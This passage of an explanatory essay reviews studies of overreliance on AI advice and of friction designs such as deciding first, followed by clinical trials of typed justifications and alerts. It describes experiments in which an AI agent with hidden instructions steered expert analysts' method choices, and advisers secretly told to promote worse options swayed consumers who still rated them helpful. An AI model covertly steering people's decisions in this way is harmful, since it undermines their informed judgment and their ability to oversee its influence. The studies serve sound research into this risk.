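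Opening the document only when the explanation looks weak is sensible if bad explanations look bad, but readers who do this won't find the mistake when a model misreads a document and explains its misreading coherently. The people who trusted the system most also tended to rely on its explanations. Warren and colleagues had lightly edited the explanations for consistency and completeness, which may have removed some warning signs that users might otherwise notice.

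The study does not show how much the documents improved decisions, because every group had them. Participants also chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so they never had to say whether a claim was true. More research takes real fact-checkers time, and a team that asked for it on every claim would avoid errors only because it never published anything.

In an early version of the experiment, participants judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit. In the first three trial sessions, they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and limited participants to five minutes per claim, partly to make them look at the AI's output. When the evidence is short and easy to reach, people may do the task themselves and use the AI only to find the documents.

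Small differences in the effort needed to check an AI's advice seem to matter. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which listing sources was associated with less overreliance, although participants opened at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect the sources helped mainly because people recognised them as credible. In their own experiment, they removed the source names, and participants tried to guess from the text how reliable each document was.

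### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Warren's participants could always ask for more research. In another set of experiments, participants could decline to answer, but almost stopped doing so once an AI answer was available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model nearly always got them wrong.

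In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, and people who could ask for the AI's answer declined 3 percent. In another, the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent with AI, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice. When the answer appeared on the screen automatically, people declined 1 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent without AI.

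Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so answering paid off on average only if the chance of being right was above 50 percent. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake still declined only 2 percent of the questions and got 17 percent right. Answering made sense given how confident they were, but they were wrong to believe the AI.

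The incentive led people to ask for advice less often and give more correct answers, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory would predict when *b* rises. In a version that reminded participants of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8 percent of the questions instead of 2 percent, while those without AI declined 41 percent.

The advice was almost always wrong (*a* was close to zero), so the experiments can't show whether access to an AI helps or harms people on ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues designed them that way so that following the advice could not be a sensible way to save effort. Several newer models answered many of the same questions correctly. The experiments also tested the effect of access to an answer, not the effect of adding reasons to it. Still, they reveal a problem with demanding justification. An explanation is supposed to help people decide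 whether they know enough to act, but people who already have an answer may make that decision before they read the explanation.

### Professional analysts and a persuasive agent

All of these tasks had correct answers. Professionals also make choices where several options are defensible, and checking a document or a drawn route can't show which is best. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how much an AI's arguments influence such choices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the trial in October 2026 with a summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*.

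The participants were 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect something had. They worked with Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code is an AI agent that can write and run programs in many steps. The analysts had to work out whether an advisory programme had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

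Each analyst had to make four decisions about method. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make the best honest case for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its views.

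Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who chose the one their agent favoured:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce, or equally | 90% |
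| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their productivity levels, or compare their changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative, or only those in the programme | 81% |

Such choices can change the conclusion even if no one makes an error. For example, if the advice helps large farms more than small ones, the programme looks better when large farms are given more weight.

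Averaged over the four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the coin flips would have produced agreement 50 percent of the time. The paper also expresses the result as an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the same finding in another form. Call the two options A and B, and let *f* be the average rate at which people follow the agent, giving equal weight to the cases where it favours A and those where it favours B. The difference between the share choosing A when the agent favours A and the share choosing A when it favours B is then:

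f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

Some analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its view. They switched 60 percent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, but only 6 percent of the time when it agreed with them. A coin flip decided whether the agent would agree, so a general tendency to change one's mind can't explain the difference.

KIberblick reports that in 77 percent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion at that point. The agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option. In 39 percent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position of their own nor asked about alternatives.

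The researchers also assigned the agent a preference about the final recommendation, but this had a weaker effect. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54 percent of the analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the alternative. In the planned analysis, which adjusted for some participant characteristics, the effect was 17 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the result was significant without those adjustments (p = 0.037), but both p-values come from one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

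When the analysts decided whether to recommend expanding or ending the programme, they already had an estimate of its effect, and the cooperative had set a threshold of 3 to 4 percent for the improvement it wanted. The agent's arguments therefore counted for less at this step. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. The options assigned to the agent for those decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the planned ones. It suggests that the agent influenced the recommendation mostly through the choice of method, where an analyst who looked only at the last step would not have noticed the influence.

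### What the trial measured

The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure its influence. An ordinary agent might mention both options, or argue less firmly for the one it prefers, so analysts might follow it less. But ordinary agents also have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Different teams using the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation.

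The trial used one model and one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. An expert in farm economics might have had firmer views about yield per hectare. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Every agent also argued for the option it recommended, so the trial can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the recommendation. People might have followed the agent nearly as often if it had written the code for one method and continued without giving reasons.

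Both options were defensible, so neither choice could be wrong. The trial therefore measured influence, and the terms overreliance and underreliance don't apply. Accepting a colleague's sound argument is a normal part of expert work, and an analyst with no strong view loses little by doing so. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

The agent may also have saved time and reduced errors. Mediafax reports that the 50 analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made serious methodological errors. The 11 analysts who worked without AI took 90 minutes, and six made serious errors. But this second group had chosen not to use the agent and had less experience on average, so the comparison is weak evidence of the agent's effect.

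One experiment suggests that this influence can also do harm. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes work by Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues, who gave 233 people advice on everyday matters such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three that were worse by design. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87 and 79 percent of participants called the two kinds of dishonest adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral one. The effect may differ in size in professional work, because these participants were consumers and the analysts' agent had instructions to stay honest.

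### Whose reasons are they?

After the task, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices. Seventy-seven percent gave at least one answer that repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent of those who completed the closing questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had those who gave it more of the credit.

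Some of the repetition has innocent explanations. There are only a few standard reasons for preferring one statistical method to another, so an analyst who had never used the agent might have given the same ones. People asked to justify a method also usually describe its advantages without mentioning who suggested it. These explanations account less well for nearly identical wording.

This matters for any design that asks the user for reasons. A company might require analysts to explain each methodological choice before a report goes out, to show a manager that a person has thought about it. Most of the analysts in the trial could have met that requirement by repeating the agent's arguments. The manager would read a competent justification but could not tell whether the analyst had weighed the alternatives. Bainbridge described operators who could fill in a log without noticing the numbers,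 and in the trial the agent had in effect already written the analysts' justifications for them.

It would be better to require the agent to provide something its case does not already contain. Turner wants to be able to say how his conclusions would change under the alternatives before he puts his name to an analysis. In the farm task, four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses. An agent could run all 16 and show how many put the programme above the cooperative's threshold. If 15 did, the choice of method would hardly matter. If eight did, the analyst would know which judgement the recommendation depended on. The manager could check the result by rerunning the code, which is much easier than working out where an argument came from.

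KIberblick reports that the researchers suggest two remedies. An agent could ask for the expert's assessment before giving its own, which is a form of cognitive forcing. It could also present the best argument for each option, as designs with two opposing AIs do.

### Counting the same information twice

Borrowed reasons can also make other people too confident in a decision. Suppose the manager starts with even odds on whether the farm programme works. The agent gives an argument that, properly weighed, makes the odds three to one in favour, or 75 percent. The analyst then recommends expansion and gives the same argument. If the manager treats this as an independent judgement of equal strength, the odds become nine to one, or 90 percent. The manager should still be at 75 percent, because the analyst has added no new information.

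The same error can occur when one person works with an AI. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add up. Let *h* now stand for the weight of what only the person knows, *m* for what only the machine knows and *s* for what both know, all measured in logarithms of the odds. The right total is h + m + s. A person who forms an opinion and then adds the AI's opinion to it as if the two were independent gets:

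(h + s) + (m + s) = h + m + 2s

The shared information counts twice, and the excess *s* grows with the overlap. A fact-checker who has read a news article may feel doubly sure of a claim when an AI rates it as probably true, even though the AI based its rating on the same article. If the shared information is misleading, the agreement makes the person more confident in a mistake. This may partly explain why some of the trivia teams kept a wrong answer after an AI teammate repeated it, although two players can also reach the same wrong answer independently.

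People can correct for overlap between the AI's evidence and their own only if they know what its advice is based on. A confidence score of 80 percent doesn't show this, and neither does a fluent paragraph that leaves out its sources. When the interface shows the documents the AI used, a fact-checker can see that the AI read the same article they just read, and that its agreement therefore adds little.

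## Making people think before they accept advice

An explanation helps only if someone reads it critically. Cognitive forcing adds a step at the moment of decision that is meant to make the user reason before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses seem to result from biased reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Teachers can warn doctors about such biases in advance, or a hospital can interrupt doctors as they decide, with a checklist, a compulsory pause or a request to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that interruptions improve diagnosis more than warnings do, and tests whether interruptions also work for AI advice.

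Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely judge each explanation on its merits, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. An explanation can improve that impression just by being there, which would account for Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues theorize that people skip checks that aren't worth the effort, which suggests another reason why forcing might work. Someone who has to answer before seeing the AI's answer has already done the task, so comparing the two answers takes little extra effort. For example, a tax program could ask the taxpayer to enter the deduction they expect before it shows its own figure. If the figures differ, the taxpayer knows where to look. But the taxpayer has to work out every deduction,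 including the many that the program would have got right.

### Three ways to hold back the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues showed pictures of meals to 199 American adults on a crowdwork website. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right one to remove about one time in ten.

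The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75 percent of the pictures. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which contained few. For example, it might overlook the rice on a plate and suggest replacing the carrots. Each suggestion came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and the estimated effects of four possible replacements. Participants could therefore catch the mistake by noticing that the rice was missing from the list.

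Two designs showed all this immediately, and one of them added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs held it back:

- **Advice on request:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Decide first, then update:** participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion.

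In another condition, participants had no AI. Each person answered 12 scored questions in each of two conditions, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. The two immediate designs did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did the three forcing designs, so the researchers mainly compared the two groups. The table gives the results for finding the main source of carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
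|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong answer when the AI was wrong | n/a | 27% | 26% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient more than three times as often and accepted the wrong suggestion less often. But people without AI still did much better on those questions, so forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from bad advice.

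The researchers had also predicted that forcing would improve performance over all questions, but the difference between 56 and 57 percent was not significant. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy from 3 to 9 percent when the AI was wrong. Over all questions, accuracy on this measure was 35 percent without forcing and 33 percent with it, which was not a significant difference either.

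Participants using either kind of design also scored far below the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time. They did so because they often rejected correct suggestions or never looked at them, and forcing did nothing to fix this. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to overreliance, but that can't be the cause, because anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75 percent.

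### When friction costs more than it saves

The formula for joint performance, J = a·r + (1 − a)·w, shows where the benefit went. The AI's accuracy *a* was 0.75, and the table gives *J* and *w*, so the remaining term is *r*, participants' accuracy when the AI was right. With immediate advice:

0.56 = 0.75·r + 0.25·0.08, so r ≈ 0.72

With forcing:

0.57 = 0.75·r + 0.25·0.27, so r ≈ 0.67

Forcing thus raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by 5 points when the AI was right. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the small loss cancelled most of the large gain. Friction pays only while the ratio of gain to loss, 0.19/0.05 = 3.8, exceeds the odds that the AI is right. It breaks even when:

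a/(1 − a) = 3.8, so a ≈ 0.79

The same values of *r* and *w* give the following joint performance at other levels of AI accuracy:

| AI accuracy | Immediate advice | Forcing | Effect of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 47% | +7 points |
| 75% | 56% | 57% | +1 point |
| 79% | 59% | 59% | none |
| 90% | 66% | 63% | −3 points |
| 95% | 69% | 65% | −4 points |

These figures are only an illustration because they come from rounded means, and rounding alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 75 to 84 percent. Buçinca and colleagues did not test the 5-point loss. Each of the two overall means has a standard error of about two points, so the true loss could be anywhere from about zero to about 10 points.

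The table's figures also depend on people behaving the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, which they probably wouldn't. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, users would rarely catch an error during the pause and might stop using it to think. They might also learn to trust the AI more and reject fewer of its correct suggestions, which would reduce the loss.

The benefit of making people think first also depends on which questions the AI gets wrong. The formula puts unaided participants' accuracy at about 40 percent on the questions the AI got right and 49 percent on those it got wrong, so the simulated AI failed on questions that people found slightly easier than the rest. If an AI's mistakes fall on cases that people also get wrong, making people think first will correct fewer answers.

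The balance also changes if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. At 95 percent accuracy, the odds that the AI is right are 19 to 1, five times the break-even ratio of 3.8. Forcing would therefore break even if accepting a wrong AI answer did five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

None of this accounts for time. Participants took 15 minutes on average for 26 questions and several questionnaires, or at most about 35 seconds per question, and a 30-second wait is nearly that long. People who use the wait to form an opinion lose little time, but those who would have accepted a correct suggestion immediately lose the full 30 seconds.

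### Giving up a correct first answer

Deciding first is the most familiar forcing step, partly because most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it to measure how advice changes people's answers. It seems to protect users only weakly from bad advice, even though they already have their own answer to compare with it. If the participants who decided first initially did as well as those without AI, about half of them had the right ingredient before they saw a wrong suggestion. But their final answers were not significantly better than those of the other forcing groups, so many of them must then have abandoned a correct answer.

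Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, observed this directly. They asked 108 people to choose which of two meals would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. For each of 20 pairs, participants chose alone, saw the choice of a generative AI model, and could then change their minds. From the researchers' counts of right and wrong answers, accuracy was:

| | Before the AI's suggestion | After |
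|---|---|---|
| AI right (1,674 answers) | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| AI wrong (486 answers) | 41.8% | 26.3% |
| All answers | 64.6% | 67.5% |

The AI alone was right 77.5 percent of the time, so leaving the choice to it would have added ten points.

In the same counts, participants who were right when the AI was wrong switched to the wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46 percent). Participants who were wrong when the AI was right switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42 percent). People were therefore no more likely to defer to the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose only because the AI was usually right when it and the participant disagreed. The professional analysts who worked with Claude Code also often gave up a preference they had already stated.

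Every participant decided before seeing the advice, so these counts don't show whether people would have done even worse if they had seen it immediately. But they show that having your own answer isn't enough to judge someone else's, because a person who chose a meal on a hunch has no reasons to weigh against AI advice that sounds confident.

Chen and colleagues then gave each participant one of six aids and a last chance to revise. In one group, participants had to rate their own confidence and estimate the AI's. In another, they considered questions that the AI had generated, such as how parts of the meal might raise blood sugar. Neither group's accuracy improved significantly (p = 0.674 and p = 0.302). Accuracy did improve (p = 0.004) in a group that saw the AI's confidence next to an estimate of their own chance of being right, which gave them new information without adding a task.

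With 18 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so the null results don't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also tested each group separately, which can't establish that one aid was better than another. They also contradict themselves about the AI's questions, reporting in one passage that the questions made participants better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, and in another that the questions made them worse at it.

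The questions may also have come too late to influence decisions. Participants reached them after choosing twice, and one person who had to rate their confidence commented, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase."

*AI Help Me Think but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two AI systems that participants used to make investment decisions. One recommended what to do, while the other, ExtendAI, asked users for their reasoning before contributing anything and then built on it. ExtendAI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending system took less mental effort and offered more new ideas.

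That trade-off seems hard to avoid. Users who give their reasons first can't copy them from the AI, which is where so many of the analysts' justifications came from. But an AI that develops what the user already thinks is less likely to raise something the user has missed. An investor who has written three paragraphs about a company's products may get a better version of that argument and still not think about the company's debts.

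### Leaving part of the explanation out

Another way to make users think is to give them an incomplete explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

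Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it more. If the benefit came mainly from making people work, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance the most.

The tasks help explain why it didn't. A person can check a proposed path by adding up the lengths of its links, and can check a correction against the grammatical rule behind it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found explanations of this kind useful. Leaving out part of such an explanation removes some of what the user needs to find the mistake. A partial explanation might do better where the full one is persuasive but hard to check, such as a fluent argument for a particular investment, but these experiments did not test that.

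### Questions about an AI's plan

In all of these tasks, the user judged an answer or a correction. Many AI tools now write a plan before doing the work, and a coding agent may ask a developer to approve one. An experiment from January 2026 tested forcing steps for people reviewing such plans. In the online experiment, 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw its plan of up to six steps and the draft it wrote from that plan. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One plan had an unsuitable step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

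Participants rated how ready the work was, completed their group's forcing step, then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. One group had to pick a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed about the project, either by choosing from suggested answers or by writing their own. Another group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

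The people who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often. They also rejected sound work least often, which would mean that they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The what-if group accepted faulty work most often, even more often than the control group, which had no forcing step. But the only statistically significant difference in overreliance was between the assumptions group and the what-if group. The researchers concluded that examining assumptions reduces overreliance most effectively, yet the assumptions group did not overrely significantly less than the control group.

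Adjusting for differences between participants and tasks makes the result harder to interpret, because it completely reverses the order of the groups. After the adjustment, the assumptions group was the least accurate, at 33 percent, compared with 52 percent for the control group and 58 percent for the what-if group. The difference between tasks also reversed, with participants less accurate on faulty plans before the adjustment and more accurate on them after it.

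The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted right answers as wrong and vice versa. In that case, the true figures would be 67 percent for the assumptions group, 48 percent for the control group and 42 percent for the what-if group, and examining assumptions would look considerably better than no forcing. But the researchers describe the two analyses as consistent and don't mention a coding error, so the benefit over no forcing remains unconfirmed.

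A question about assumptions might work because it gives the reviewer something specific to compare with the task. In a follow-up think-aloud study with 12 people, one participant skimmed the draft and was unsure how to begin checking it. When shown the question about assumptions, that participant noticed that a step relied on information missing from the source document. The what-if question requires people to imagine a failure and trace its consequences through the rest of the plan. Many participants instead used it as a prompt to check the plan's logic again.

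Besides slowing people down, the assumptions exercise gave them a short list of assumptions the plan might depend on, which GPT-4o had written in advance as suggested answers. Some of the benefit could come from that list rather than from having to think about it. Having users write every assumption themselves would separate the two effects, though it would probably take more effort.

Users' overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. However, only two of the AI's five plans were sound. With that mix, a forcing step needs to add only two thirds of a point of accuracy on faulty plans for every point it loses on sound ones to keep overall accuracy from falling. With a larger share of sound plans, it would need to add more.

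### Who benefits, and who minds

In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They worried that forcing might mainly help people who already think hard, so they split participants at the median score and analyzed each half separately.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy in finding the main source of carbohydrates by similar amounts in both halves, from 8 to 29 percent among high scorers and from 9 to 26 percent among low scorers. The halves differed more on the measure that also required choosing the best replacement. High scorers improved from 2 to 11 percent and low scorers from 3 to 6 percent, and only the high scorers' gain was significant. That suggests a larger benefit for people who enjoy thinking, but a significant result in only one half doesn't prove that the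 halves differ. Over all questions, neither half improved.

Enjoying thinking did not protect people from bad advice. When the advice came immediately, people who scored high on this trait accepted 77 percent of the wrong suggestions, while low scorers accepted 50 percent. The low scorers were no better at finding the right answer, however, because they more often picked a different wrong ingredient.

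*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also reports that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations. In the plan experiment, a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, was a better predictor of whether people revised their first rating than the type of forcing step was. More open-minded participants revised less often, perhaps because they had reviewed the work more carefully the first time.

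People can like a design that does not help them. In the meal experiment, participants who trusted and liked their design more did worse when the AI was wrong, and those who found the task harder did better at finding the main source of carbohydrates. Differences between participants, rather than between designs, may explain part of this, since a trusting person is likely both to rate an AI highly and to accept its mistakes. In the plan experiment, participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

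On a five-point scale, participants' wish to use the system often averaged 3.78 with immediate advice and 3.62 with forcing, a difference that was not significant. They found the forcing designs more complex. Among the high scorers, though, both trust and the wish to use the system fell significantly with forcing, while the low scorers' ratings barely changed. The people who seemed to gain most from forcing therefore liked it less than immediate advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that designers could use stricter forcing for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, since they may need it more and seem to mind it less.

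They also suggest using friction only in cases where it is likely to improve the decision. If the AI's confidence scores are accurate, the break-even calculation can be applied to each case separately, using the AI's probability of being right on that case instead of its average accuracy. With the values from the meal experiment, a tax program would ask the taxpayer to decide first only on deductions where its confidence was below about 79 percent, and would show its answer immediately for the rest. The taxpayer would be interrupted less and would keep most of the protection, except against mistakes the program was confident about.

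## Doctors required to type a reason

The forcing designs in the meal experiment made people wait or decide first, but didn't require them to explain their choices in writing. Clinics and hospitals have tried requiring written reasons from practising doctors for months at a time. When an order breaks a rule in the software, the doctor may have to type a justification before the order goes through. The rules are fixed in advance (for example, acute bronchitis doesn't call for antibiotics), so these systems are much simpler than an AI that assesses each patient.

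### The antibiotic trial

Doctors prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and bronchitis even though viruses cause most of these illnesses and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) quotes the researcher Jason Doctor as saying that at least one in three American antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory infections is unnecessary, and that education, reminders and alerts had done little to change this. Jason Doctor and his colleagues suspected that most clinicians already knew the guidelines, so their trial protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, proposed targeting clinicians' motives instead of their knowledge.

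*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the clinicians received education on the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three of the following interventions for 18 months.

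The first intervention, accountable justification, demanded a reason from clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections. A prompt asked them to type the reason in their own words, and it then appeared in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If they left the box empty, "no justification given" appeared instead. Cancelling the antibiotic removed the prompt. The second intervention, suggested alternatives, interrupted the same order with a list of other treatments but didn't ask for a reason. The third, peer comparison, was a monthly email comparing the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the clinicians who had the lowest rates.

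The main outcome was the share of visits for flu, acute bronchitis and similar infections at which doctors prescribed antibiotics against guidelines.

| | Start of trial | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (education only) | 24.1% | 13.1% | n/a |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
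| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

Accountable justification therefore prevented about seven unnecessary prescriptions per 100 visits. But the control group's rate fell by 11 points without it, so most of the 18-point drop would probably have happened anyway. Education, a long-term decline in prescribing and doctors knowing they were in a trial could all have contributed. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a smaller pilot of the same three interventions. The overall rate fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year, which left few prescriptions for a prompt to prevent, and none of the interventions had a significant effect on prescribing for these infections.

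The prompt added little work. It appeared only when a clinician was about to write a prescription that the guidelines almost never support, so clinicians who followed the guidelines never had to type a reason. A clinician with an unusual patient could still prescribe by writing a sentence.

It is less clear whether having to type a reason made clinicians think more carefully. Some may have realised that they had no good justification, but others may have dropped the order to save time or to avoid a colleague reading a weak excuse. Peer comparison reduced prescribing nearly as much without interrupting orders or requiring an explanation, so concern for reputation may be enough. The interruption itself might matter too, because suggested alternatives also interrupted orders and had an estimated effect almost as large, though it was not statistically significant. The trial would have needed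 a group that typed reasons nobody else could read to separate the effect of thinking about a reason from the effect of having colleagues see it.

### After the prompts stopped

*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed the practices for a year after the interventions ended. The follow-up covered 7,489 visits for infections that don't call for antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The prescribing rates at the start of the follow-up are about a percentage point higher than the trial's final figures.

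| | When the interventions ended | 12 months later | Change compared with control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | n/a |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | +3.8 (−10.3 to 17.9) |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | +6.5 (4.2 to 8.8) |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | +3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) |

By the end of the year, clinicians who had been typing reasons had lost most of their advantage, and their prescribing no longer differed significantly from the control group's. The peer comparison group's prescribing was still lower than the control group's. The prompt seems to have changed what clinicians did mainly while it was in place. This fits the protocol's assumption that they already knew the guidelines. If so, they had nothing to learn from the prompt, and they lost the motive to avoid writing a justification once nobody asked for one.

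Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, but were less likely to notice when a monthly email stopped coming. They also think peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Debra Goff, a pharmacist who was not involved in the trial, told CIDRAP more bluntly that doctors are competitive and nobody wants to be a "low performer". The practices had volunteered, so the effects might differ among clinicians less interested in changing. In Healio, Jason Doctor advised leaving such prompts in place permanently, since they cost little.

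### Reasons typed to get past an alert

Hospital software also warns doctors about combinations of drugs. These warnings are much easier to trigger than the antibiotic prompt, and many concern risks that the doctor already knows about or that hardly matter for the patient. Clinicians ignore many of them, especially those they consider unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient safety site. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

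If nine in ten warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides nine in ten may be right every time, so a high override rate doesn't show carelessness. The danger is that doctors stop reading the alerts and dismiss the tenth as well. Requiring a typed reason is supposed to prevent this, but a doctor who has already dismissed 20 alerts that morning can type "will monitor" into the next one without reading it. Developers who approve coding agents' actions face a similar problem.

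*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether requiring a response helps. The alert warned clinicians against prescribing anti-inflammatory painkillers together with warfarin, which prevents blood clots, because the combination increases the risk of bleeding. Half of the clinicians saw a standard commercial alert that they could ignore, and the other half had to respond to a customised one. Clinicians dropped the drug that triggered the alert after 25 percent of the customised alerts and 28 percent of the standard ones, which was not a significant difference.

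The typed reasons are sometimes more useful to the people who maintain the software than to the doctor who writes them. In *Cranky Comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) used the comments clinicians left when overriding alerts to examine 120 alert rules, and judged 62 of them to be broken. Irritated words in the comments were a better sign of a broken rule than the number of comments. Typing reasons wastes the doctor's time if nobody reads them, but a hospital that does read them can repair or remove bad alerts, and doctors may then take the remaining alerts more seriously.

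### An alert that blocked the order

Because doctors can easily dismiss warnings, some hospitals make certain orders nearly impossible to complete. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of this approach at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. The trial concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin more likely to bleed. Under existing policy, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to keep receiving these calls or to receive a new alert.

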